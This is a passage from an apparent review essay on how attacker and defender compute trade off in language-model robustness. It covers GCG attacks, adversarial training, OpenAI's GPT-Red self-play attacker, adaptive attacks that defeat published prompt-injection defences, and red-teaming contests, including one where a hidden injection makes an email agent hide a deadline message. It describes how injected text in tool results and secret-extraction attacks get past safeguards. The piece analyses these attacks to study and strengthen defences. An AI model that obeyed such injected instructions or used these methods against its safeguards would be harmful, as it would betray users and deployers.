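Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. The GCG attack succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Results for newer models are also mixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and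 the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

Adversarial training worked much better than size alone. Each round had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the ordinary training data.
3. Train the model on them and save a copy for testing.

The researchers lengthened GCG's search from 8 steps to 64 over the rounds of training against it, because short attacks rarely beat the later versions of the model. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples.

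Most of the defender's computation in this method probably goes into attacking its own model. Running 200 attacks of eight steps each takes about 210,000 forward passes, at the 131 passes per step used earlier for GCG, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000 passes. Reusing stored results for the unchanged part of each prompt would narrow that gap, but the longer attacks in later rounds would widen it again. A more efficient attack would therefore save computation for both the defender and the attacker. Howe and colleagues suggest that searching over a model's internal activity, which takes less computation than searching over tokens, could shift the advantage to the defender.

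### What happens when both budgets double

Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship using the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate:

odds = c × A^a

Here A is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants for a given model and task. The success rate grows as A^a while successes are rare, and the failure rate shrinks as A^(−a) once failures are rare. This decline in the failure rate has the same form as the power law for repeated attempts.

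A simple extension shows what determines the exchange rate. Suppose that adversarial training with compute D divides the odds by D^d:

odds = c × A^a / D^d

To keep the odds constant as D grows, the attacker must raise A^a in proportion to D^d. A must therefore grow as D^(d/a), so the slope on the chart is d/a. The slope is below 1 when a given percentage increase in attack compute changes the odds more than the same percentage increase in training does.

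Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attack needed to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. For all nine Pythia models they tested, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters, the slope was below 1, meaning that doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. One coauthor, Gleave, had earlier written in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) that a defender could double the compute an attacker needed by doubling the compute for adversarial training, though the defender was already using orders of magnitude more.

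The chart gives both budgets as shares of the computation used for pretraining, which produced the original language model. The defender's axis runs from roughly 0.01% to 1%, and the attacker's from a hundred-millionth to a millionth. Howe and colleagues count the whole training run for the defender but only the search on a single input for the attacker.

Suppose, using numbers from those ranges, that the defender has spent 0.1% of pretraining compute and the attacker must spend a millionth of pretraining compute per input to succeed 2% of the time. The defender has spent 1,000 times as much as the attacker spends on one input. After searching on 1,000 inputs, the attacker has spent as much as the defender and can expect about 20 successes.

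The researchers don't report numerical slopes, so assume a slope of 0.7. If the defender uses ten times as much compute for training, the compute an attacker needs per input rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. The attacker can then search on 2,000 inputs before its total matches the defender's, up from 1,000, which favors the attacker. But the extra training takes 0.9% of pretraining compute, and it adds about four millionths of pretraining compute to the attacker's search on each input. If attackers search on more than about 2,250 inputs, the training adds more to their total compute than to the defender's. A slope below 1 means that training has diminishing returns, but it can still be worthwhile. The calculation changes if an attacker can reuse one string on thousands of inputs.

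On the chart, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which favours the defender. Larger models need fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, although each round takes more computation. Howe and colleagues infer that, if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. That is a demanding standard, because the search on a single input would have to take more computation than all the adversarial training. For every model tested, doubling both budgets still helped the attacker.

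### The same attack at the start of the prompt

These slopes apply to an attack that the defender has trained against. Howe and colleagues also tested the hardened models on attacks that weren't used in training. Training against GCG gave models of every size good protection against the weaker BEAST attack. Training against random tokens helped much less against GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less.

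The protection depended heavily on where the added tokens were. When the researchers put them 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, but some small models lost much of theirs. When they put the tokens at the start, no model kept its protection reliably.

An attack at the start of the input takes more computation per step because the model has to process everything after the changed text again, whereas results for a fixed opening can be stored and reused. For this reason, the researchers tested this attack with only one random seed. An attacker might still prefer it if the defender's training does almost nothing to stop it.

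A defender could also train on attacks at the start of the prompt, but that requires running another search, and the defender would still have many other places and styles to cover. The slope for a familiar attack is therefore close to the defender's best case. When Howe and colleagues repeated the compute comparison with unfamiliar attacks, the slopes were worse for the defender.

### How the defender's bill grows with the model

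Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data released by Howe and colleagues to study how much adversarial training a model of a given size needs. Canale registered the analysis before examining the outcomes, so the method could not be chosen to produce an attractive result. The main test covered eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. To meet the target, a model had to hold a 128-step GCG attack to a success rate of at most 10%, stay within that limit at the next check, and lose no more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

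The computation needed grew as

defence compute ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows about 340-fold and the defence compute about 33-fold. Pretraining compute also grows 340-fold, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text. The share of pretraining compute needed for the defence therefore fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

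This exponent and the slopes measured by Howe and colleagues are all below 1, but the exponent favours the defender and the slopes favour the attacker. Howe and colleagues keep the model fixed and measure how much more an attacker must spend when the defender trains more, so a low slope is bad for the defender. Canale keeps the attack at 128 steps and measures how much more training the defender needs as the model grows. A low exponent means that defence takes up a shrinking share of the budget.

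Each step of the attack runs the target model, so the compute for 128 steps grows in proportion to N. If the defender's compute grows only as N^0.60, the ratio of attacker to defender compute grows as N^0.40, or about tenfold across these eight models. This matches the shift towards the defender that Howe and colleagues saw in their lines.

At that rate, though, the defender would need a far larger model to reach parity on a single input. A 128-step attack takes roughly a millionth of pretraining compute, so hardening the largest of the eight models took about 300 times as much compute as the attack. Closing a 300-fold gap at a rate of N^0.40 would require a model about 1.6 million times larger, and even a 100-fold gap would require one 100,000 times larger.

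The exponent may also be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models up to 60 rounds of training, with attacks that strengthened slowly, and gave the largest only a few rounds. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute figures for small models. The four smallest models shared a training schedule and had an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question. The exponent also appeared to rise with model size, but this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

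The choice of training attack had a clearer effect. After training against random tokens, no model of any size got GCG's success rate down to the 10% target on any of the four tasks Canale analysed. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Training against random tokens therefore has no exponent to compare.

### An attacker that builds on its failures

Large developers now use language models to find attacks for adversarial training. They can train such a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that work. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), this lets one model practise on many tasks, so the developer doesn't have to search from scratch on each one.

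OpenAI has done this on the largest published scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model trained mainly on prompt injection, with some training on jailbreaks. In a typical injection test, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a few unimportant files. It writes an attack, tries it on the defending model, and revises it based on the response. It submits a final version when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time.

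The researchers compared this sequential search with independent attempts, using an attacker without GPT-Red's training. The attacker had to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. Both methods succeeded more often with more calls to the defender. Sequential search succeeded more often than independent attempts for the same number of calls, and its lead grew with more calls.

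In one attack, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. An attacker making independent random guesses would need 10,000 on average. If each query ruled out half of the remaining PINs, 14 would be enough. Most attacks can't narrow the possibilities so efficiently, but an attacker that learns even a little from each failure can do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

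A count of calls doesn't include the compute used to reread earlier attempts. GPT-Red also often gets more information than an outside attacker would. Its feedback can include everything the defender did after the attack, the probability the defender gave to each token, and judgments from other models.

### Training both sides at once

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and defender train against each other. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. GPT-Red experiments before submitting one attack. The system discards the experiments, checks that the attack follows the rules, and lets the defender continue its task with the attack in place. It rewards GPT-Red if the attack succeeds and the defender if it resists and finishes the task, so a defender that simply stops working earns less.

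In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current method, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones, even against defenders from earlier in the run. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that didn't learn. Those defenders improved more slowly and ended up less robust, even when the attacker could query them and revise its attacks.

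When the attacker trained against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker was targeting each defender's particular weaknesses. A defender trained on the resulting attacks is exposed to a wider range of them.

The final training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a human prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers.

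Training also helped the attacker get more from its run-time computation. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. As the attackers used more tokens, both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### How much did GPT-5.6 gain?

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks out of training, so that some tests would involve unfamiliar work.

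| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red | The Sol version failed on 0.05% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the contest scenarios, with queries to the model | Attack success below 4% |
| Attacks that people had written for the contest | Resisted all of them, after the researchers corrected one grading error |
| Stronger attacks, unfamiliar datasets and agentic coding | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% on one test |

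In the last row, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded, so the first row alone doesn't show that OpenAI had nearly solved prompt injection. The last row doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use either, because Wallace and colleagues chose those attacks to be difficult and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

OpenAI reports that injected text imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checked whether the newer model was safer only because it refused more or did less, and found no loss of normal capabilities.

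OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and designed most of the tests. It also trained the defender last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the exercise with the 4% result, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack, but it hadn't trained against that model. The exercise also left out OpenAI's other safeguards, which would make a real attack harder.

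Yin and colleagues show what can happen when the attacker trains last. Within ten attempts, their attacking model succeeded in 6.1% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra before its final stage of training, and in 45.0% after further reinforcement learning against Terra. They also tested the trained attacker on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family, without any training against it. It succeeded 2.9% of the time on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten.

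If every case against Sol had the same 2.9% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would have broken about 25% of them. The actual share was much lower, which suggests that the weaknesses were concentrated in a few cases. Within ten attempts, the attacker broke 16.7% of cases involving GitHub, compared with about 3% of those involving shopping and everyday tasks. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol, which costs considerably more to query than Terra. Sol's price therefore gave it some protection from them, but a richer attacker could pay for that training.

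The gains may also be specific to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated versions of GPT-5.6 released for ChatGPT in August 2026 resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI ran those tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, whereas the GPT-Red evaluations used roughly the equivalent of high reasoning. The model versions also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of reasoning.

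### Why GPT-Red gives no exchange rate

Calculating an exchange rate between attack compute and defensive training compute requires two defenders with known training budgets and the attack budget that breaks each one equally often. OpenAI has published success rates for attacks on successive models, but not how much compute it used for each model's adversarial training. The models also differ in many other ways, and each one since the GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 generation had already been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

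OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. If failures are rare and attempts are independent, an attacker would need about six times as many attempts to succeed. The slope would be 1 if OpenAI had increased its adversarial training sixfold, about 0.8 for a tenfold increase, and above 2 for a doubling. The published results don't show which is closest. The factor of six is also uncertain because GPT-Red's attempts aren't independent.

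OpenAI gives one absolute figure for the computing time it used on safety tests. It spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are jailbreaks that work on many different requests. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work. There is no matching estimate of how much computing time an outsider would need to find a jailbreak that OpenAI missed.

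To measure the exchange rate between attacker and defender training, OpenAI could train several copies of one model with different amounts of adversarial training, then train new attackers against each copy using several different amounts of compute. Howe and colleagues could run a similar set of experiments because their models were small and the GCG attack needs no training. With an attacker that takes as much compute to train as GPT-Red, each combination could require another large training run.

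## Do the gains survive attackers who adapt to the defence?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested the result, so the defender adapted last. In ordinary use, the attacker usually adapts last, because anyone can query a released model and its defences, see where they fail and write attacks specifically for them.

### Why a fixed test flatters the defender

A fixed test set contains attacks that existed before the defence did. Developers try several defences and publish one against which those attacks have a low success rate. An attacker then looks for the attack that succeeds most often against the published defence. The success rate of that strongest attack can't be lower than the rate on the test set, because the attacker can always reuse the old attacks.

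The general result from game theory is

max over a of [min over d of S(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of S(a, d)]

The attacker and the defender each do at least as well by moving second as by moving first. Suppose there are 20 styles of attack and a defence can block any five of them. If the attacker commits to one style first, the defender blocks it. If the defender commits first, 15 styles still work, and an attacker who tries a different style each time succeeds by the sixth attempt. Testing the defence on only the five blocked styles would give an attack success rate of zero.

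Attackers can also adapt to longer reasoning. Although the model reasons after the attack arrives, the developer has already fixed how it reasons, so an attacker with enough queries can look for inputs that work despite the reasoning, much as the Go adversary trained against KataGo's search. The best evidence therefore comes from tests in which attackers search for such inputs while the defence is running.

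### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
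2. Score each candidate by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the search with what it has learned, and start again.

Four kinds of attacker ran this loop, with very different budgets.

| Attacker | How it searches | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the model's weights to choose tokens, with the GCG method | 500 steps of 512 candidates each, in GCG's original form |
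| Reinforcement learning | A language model revises its attack after each response, and training updates its weights | 32 sessions of five attempts for each example |
| Evolutionary search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its maximum reasoning budget, rewrites earlier attempts eight at a time | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| People | Contestants write attacks by hand and watch how the agent responds | More than 500 contestants and $20,000 in prizes |

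The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12. Three of the defences only changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Another three trained the model on known attacks. One of those, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents. The evolutionary search raised that rate to 96%. Four defences were filters, and the remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

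The next table gives the results of the evolutionary search on AgentDojo for two models. The median number of queries to the first success excludes searches that failed. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: success | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
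| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

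AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and ran the standard test would therefore have recorded a perfect score that was not due to the defence.

### Which of the defences used extra inference compute?

None of the 12 defences made the model reason for longer, so these results don't directly test the defence that Zaremba and colleagues studied. Several did use extra computation on each request. The filters run an additional classifier, which is small in at least three of the four cases. Data Sentinel prompts a second language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON uses the most extra computation, running the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs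 make the same tool call, the planted text probably caused it.

MELON roughly doubles the defender's computation, so the change in the median number of queries the search needed gives a rough estimate of how the attacker's queries scale with the defender's computation. The median rose by a factor of 1.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.9 on GPT-5 Mini and 2.1 on MetaSecAlign's model, and fell slightly on Llama 3.3 70B. On a log-log scale, the slopes are about 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.1. They are probably too low, because the medians exclude failed searches, which were more common with MELON on all four models. A single doubling also can't show what a third or fourth run would add.

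Information about the defence helped this attacker, as did compute. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of how MELON works, it soon found attacks that acted only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Reading a published paper takes an attacker little effort, so a defence that depends on secrecy can lose much of its value without any increase in the attacker's compute.

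PIGuard looks better than MELON on compute alone. On Gemini, it multiplied the attacker's median number of queries by 3.5, and a small classifier adds little to the computation of a large model. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks about half of legitimate tasks will block some attacks too, and a chart of attacker compute against defender compute would not show the lost tasks.

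### People against the search program

On the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the human contestants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The contestants also needed fewer queries, with the best using as few as 50. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently while the search had one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

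Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks can show that a defence is broken but can't yet show that it is sound. Their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they expect that several parallel runs would do better than one long one. If so, the program's 69% result depends as much on how it used its 800 queries as on the defences.

They left out one family of defences, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios, but these agents can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read.

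### The same model with and without reasoning

The human contest also provides rare evidence on reasoning under adaptive attack, because it included some models at two reasoning settings. Contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in five scenarios, both with a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens and with no reasoning budget. Each scenario had one version with no added defence and one with a defence from the list above. The table gives the share of submitted attacks that succeeded.

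| Scenario | No added defence: without reasoning | With reasoning | Added defence: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat, first task | 9.3% | 4.7% | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| Team chat, second task | 28.8% | 10.7% | 43.7% | 21.4% |
| Office work, first task | 2.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Office work, second task | 4.4% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Travel booking | 2.9% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 32.5% |

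Reasoning lowered the success rate in both team-chat tasks and raised it in the other three. In all five tasks, the direction was the same with and without the added defence, which would be surprising if the differences were only noise. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend on the task, as *Risky-Bench* found for agents under other attacks.

The sizes of the differences are less reliable. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and a few persistent people could greatly change a model's attack success rate. That might also explain why attacks often succeeded more with an added defence than without one. Contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning as it worked. Longer reasoning shows an attacker more about why the last attempt failed, and this alone could cancel some of the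 benefit of reasoning for longer.

A smaller comparison used GPT-5. In the first office task, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time at low effort and 2.3% at medium. Adding MELON reversed the order, with 2.4% succeeding at low effort and 1.1% at medium.

### What large public contests measured

Gray Swan, a security company, has run much larger contests with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models over a month. Across 44 scenarios, participants had to make simulated agents break the rules of their deployment, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of behaviour it faced. Instructions hidden in outside data worked 27.1% of the time, compared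 with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then assembled 4,700 of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten broke nearly all of them for most models. Those ten attempts are far more likely to succeed than ten new ones, because each had already beaten some model. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. An attacker can therefore run the compute-heavy search once, against a robust model, and use very little compute to attack the rest.

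*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts on each model were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

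Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly constant rate during the contest, so contestants as a group were neither running out of attacks nor getting much better at them. This doesn't contradict the flattening curves for best-of-N attacks, because those curves count each request once, while the contest total includes repeated successes on the same scenario. The averages also hide differences in skill, since a small number of people produced a large share of the successes. Contestants had some help that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action to aim for.

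According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held the contest six times by August 2026, and developers are now sponsoring a public bounty for injections against agents in software that customers use. Attackers face new models and scenarios in each round of the contest, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed test.

### Why a weak correlation proves little

Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between robustness and a model's size, capability or inference compute. The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that reasoning doesn't protect models, although people sometimes cite the result as evidence of this.

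Attack success rates in the second contest varied 17-fold between models. In OpenAI's test with forty people, the highest reasoning level roughly doubled the attempts an attacker needed. Suppose that reasoning halves the attack success rate for every model that uses it, and that training and other causes spread the rates about as widely as in the contest, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A comparison of 11 models that reason with 11 that don't would then detect the halving only about half of the time. If developers of weaker models happened to use more reasoning, more reasoning could even correlate with higher attack success.

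The second contest provides little evidence about reasoning, because Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off for all but three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three, did worst, but nobody attacked the same model with reasoning off for comparison.

Zou and colleagues report two comparisons that hold the model fixed, which makes them better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became marginally more robust with reasoning on, and o3-mini became negligibly more robust when it reasoned for longer. Zou and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, but it does count against a large, general benefit, at least for early-2025 models facing attacks that people had already refined.

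### Success after one, ten and a hundred attempts

Anthropic's system cards, which report on the abilities and risks of its major models, have included prompt injection results by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

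The attacks broke 63% of cases within 100 attempts. If every case had the same 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, they would have broken 99%. The gap suggests the usual mix of easy and hard cases. The unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.25. If that exponent held, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of cases.

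Later Claude models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt on the ART benchmark and still near zero after 100. Anthropic reported that its successor, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card for those two newer models, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

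This is a large change from 2025, when ten attacks from the same benchmark broke nearly every scenario for most models. Part of the change may be because ART consists of attacks that people wrote against older models, so a model released a year later faces attacks that weren't adapted to it. The adaptive attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on almost a third of tasks. Sonnet 5 is a smaller model than Opus 5 or Mythos, and the tests differ, so the gap between the two results can't be due to adaptation alone.

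Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate for such attacks on coding agents of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Each scenario allowed 200 attempts, and the meaning of the 0.41% depends on whether it counts scenarios or attempts. If it is the share of scenarios that broke within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would break an average scenario about 56% of the time.

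Few other developers have published comparable numbers. In March 2026, VentureBeat contrasted OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 with an outside test by the company Promptfoo. In that test, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over longer conversations. OpenAI's card had no equivalent measure of how the model performs against persistent attackers.

### Paying people to break a trained model

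*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test with human attackers of whether the gains from training survive adaptation. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict: first the system's, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. During training, an attacking model kept probing the current version of the defender and revising its attacks, so the attacks grew harder as the defender improved.

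They then hired 127 people to attack the original model, the trained one, and the trained one with an output monitor. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that reads each reply and blocks those that break the hierarchy. A program could check most of the rules the models had to follow, such as never revealing a PIN. The people who succeeded against a given system on a given type of task split a bounty, usually $510, so each earned more when fewer succeeded. The last column of the table divides all attempts by the number of tasks broken.

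| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 91 |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 448 |
| After training, with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 607 |

The rise from 32.8 to 52.4 attempts understates the gain, because it includes people who gave up. Attackers had to make about five times as many attempts for each task they broke. Guo and colleagues' figure for the success rate per attempt fell by a similar factor, from 1.5% to 0.4%. So a large part of the benefit remained when attackers could see each failure and try again, though they still broke more than one task in ten.

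The monitor is the part that uses inference compute. If reading and judging a reply takes about as much computation as writing it, the monitor doubles the defender's inference compute and multiplies the attempts per broken task by about 1.35, a slope of roughly 0.4. That estimate is loose because it depends on 31 broken tasks without the monitor and 19 with it, a difference of less than two standard errors.

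The monitor looked less useful on fixed tests. Guo and colleagues tried several additions at run time, including a monitor, a second model that rewrites replies, and a choice among four sampled answers. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. On the trained model, the additions improved robustness slightly but reduced ability by more, and a few made both worse. This conflicts with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis that robust models gain more from inference compute, although a model that already resists 94% of the attacks in a test has little room to improve on it.

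The monitor helped more against an attacker that could learn than it had in the fixed test. Guo and colleagues froze the trained defender's weights and used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it. The attacker's success rate climbed steadily, but it stayed lower and rose more slowly when the monitor was running. The fixed test had made the monitor look almost useless, whereas such tests usually make a defence look too good.

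### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Defenders can reply that they never expected to stop every attacker. People buy locks even though a burglar with unlimited time can open most of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues made this case using the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a defence. Requiring five times as many attempts per success is a real increase in that effort.

Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with a cipher that would take more computing than anyone has, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. But they also say they aimed to find out whether defences work, not how hard each one is to break, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to deploy a filter. They call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

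Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how long defences last against a persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their attacking program sent Gemini 2.5 Pro ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, trying to extract three secrets from its instructions. With no defence, the model revealed all three almost at once. Five simple defences, most of them a few extra lines in the prompt, lasted between 39 and 277 rounds, or about 390 to 2,770 messages. These defences added very little computation but greatly increased the number of messages the attacker had to send.

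Deep's team found that repeating the rules after the user's text held out longest of the five, but that result looks less secure beside the search by Nasr and colleagues. Nasr's team tried a similar repetition on the same model, and the median search needed 14 queries instead of 13. The gap has several possible causes, since the two attackers had different goals and Deep's team seems to have run most of its campaigns only once. Another possible cause is that the work a defence imposes depends heavily on the attacker's skill, so a work factor measured with a weak attacker will shrink against a better one.

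The failures in the longer test also came suddenly. For most of each campaign the attacker got nothing or a harmless fragment, and then a single round produced the secrets. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel was similar, with scores that stayed low for much of the training and then rose rapidly. A defender can use the laws for independent attempts to estimate the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first few hundred, but can't make the same estimate for an attacker that is still learning. It is therefore unclear how much more the five defences would have leaked after round 25, by which point none had given up all of the secrets.

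One defence, an output filter, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. It was a fixed rule, in ordinary code outside the model, that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the scoring program looked for the same exact text as the filter. An altered version of the secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues work mostly for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. They write in their abstract that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, yet when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced only fragments and no secret.

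Whether making attacks harder is enough depends most on how often the attacker has to repeat the work. Someone who wants one answer from one well-defended model has to do all the work for that answer, and may give up, as most of the people in the *IH-Challenge* test did. But some general strategies in the second Gray Swan contest worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and across several families of models. If an attacker can use one discovery in 21 places, a defence that makes the discovery take five times as much effort still leaves the effort per target at about a quarter of what a single undefended target would have taken. The defender can offset this by detecting and blocking the attack before it has been used many times, which depends more on speed and monitoring than on computation per answer.

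## What does the contest cost each side in a deployed system?

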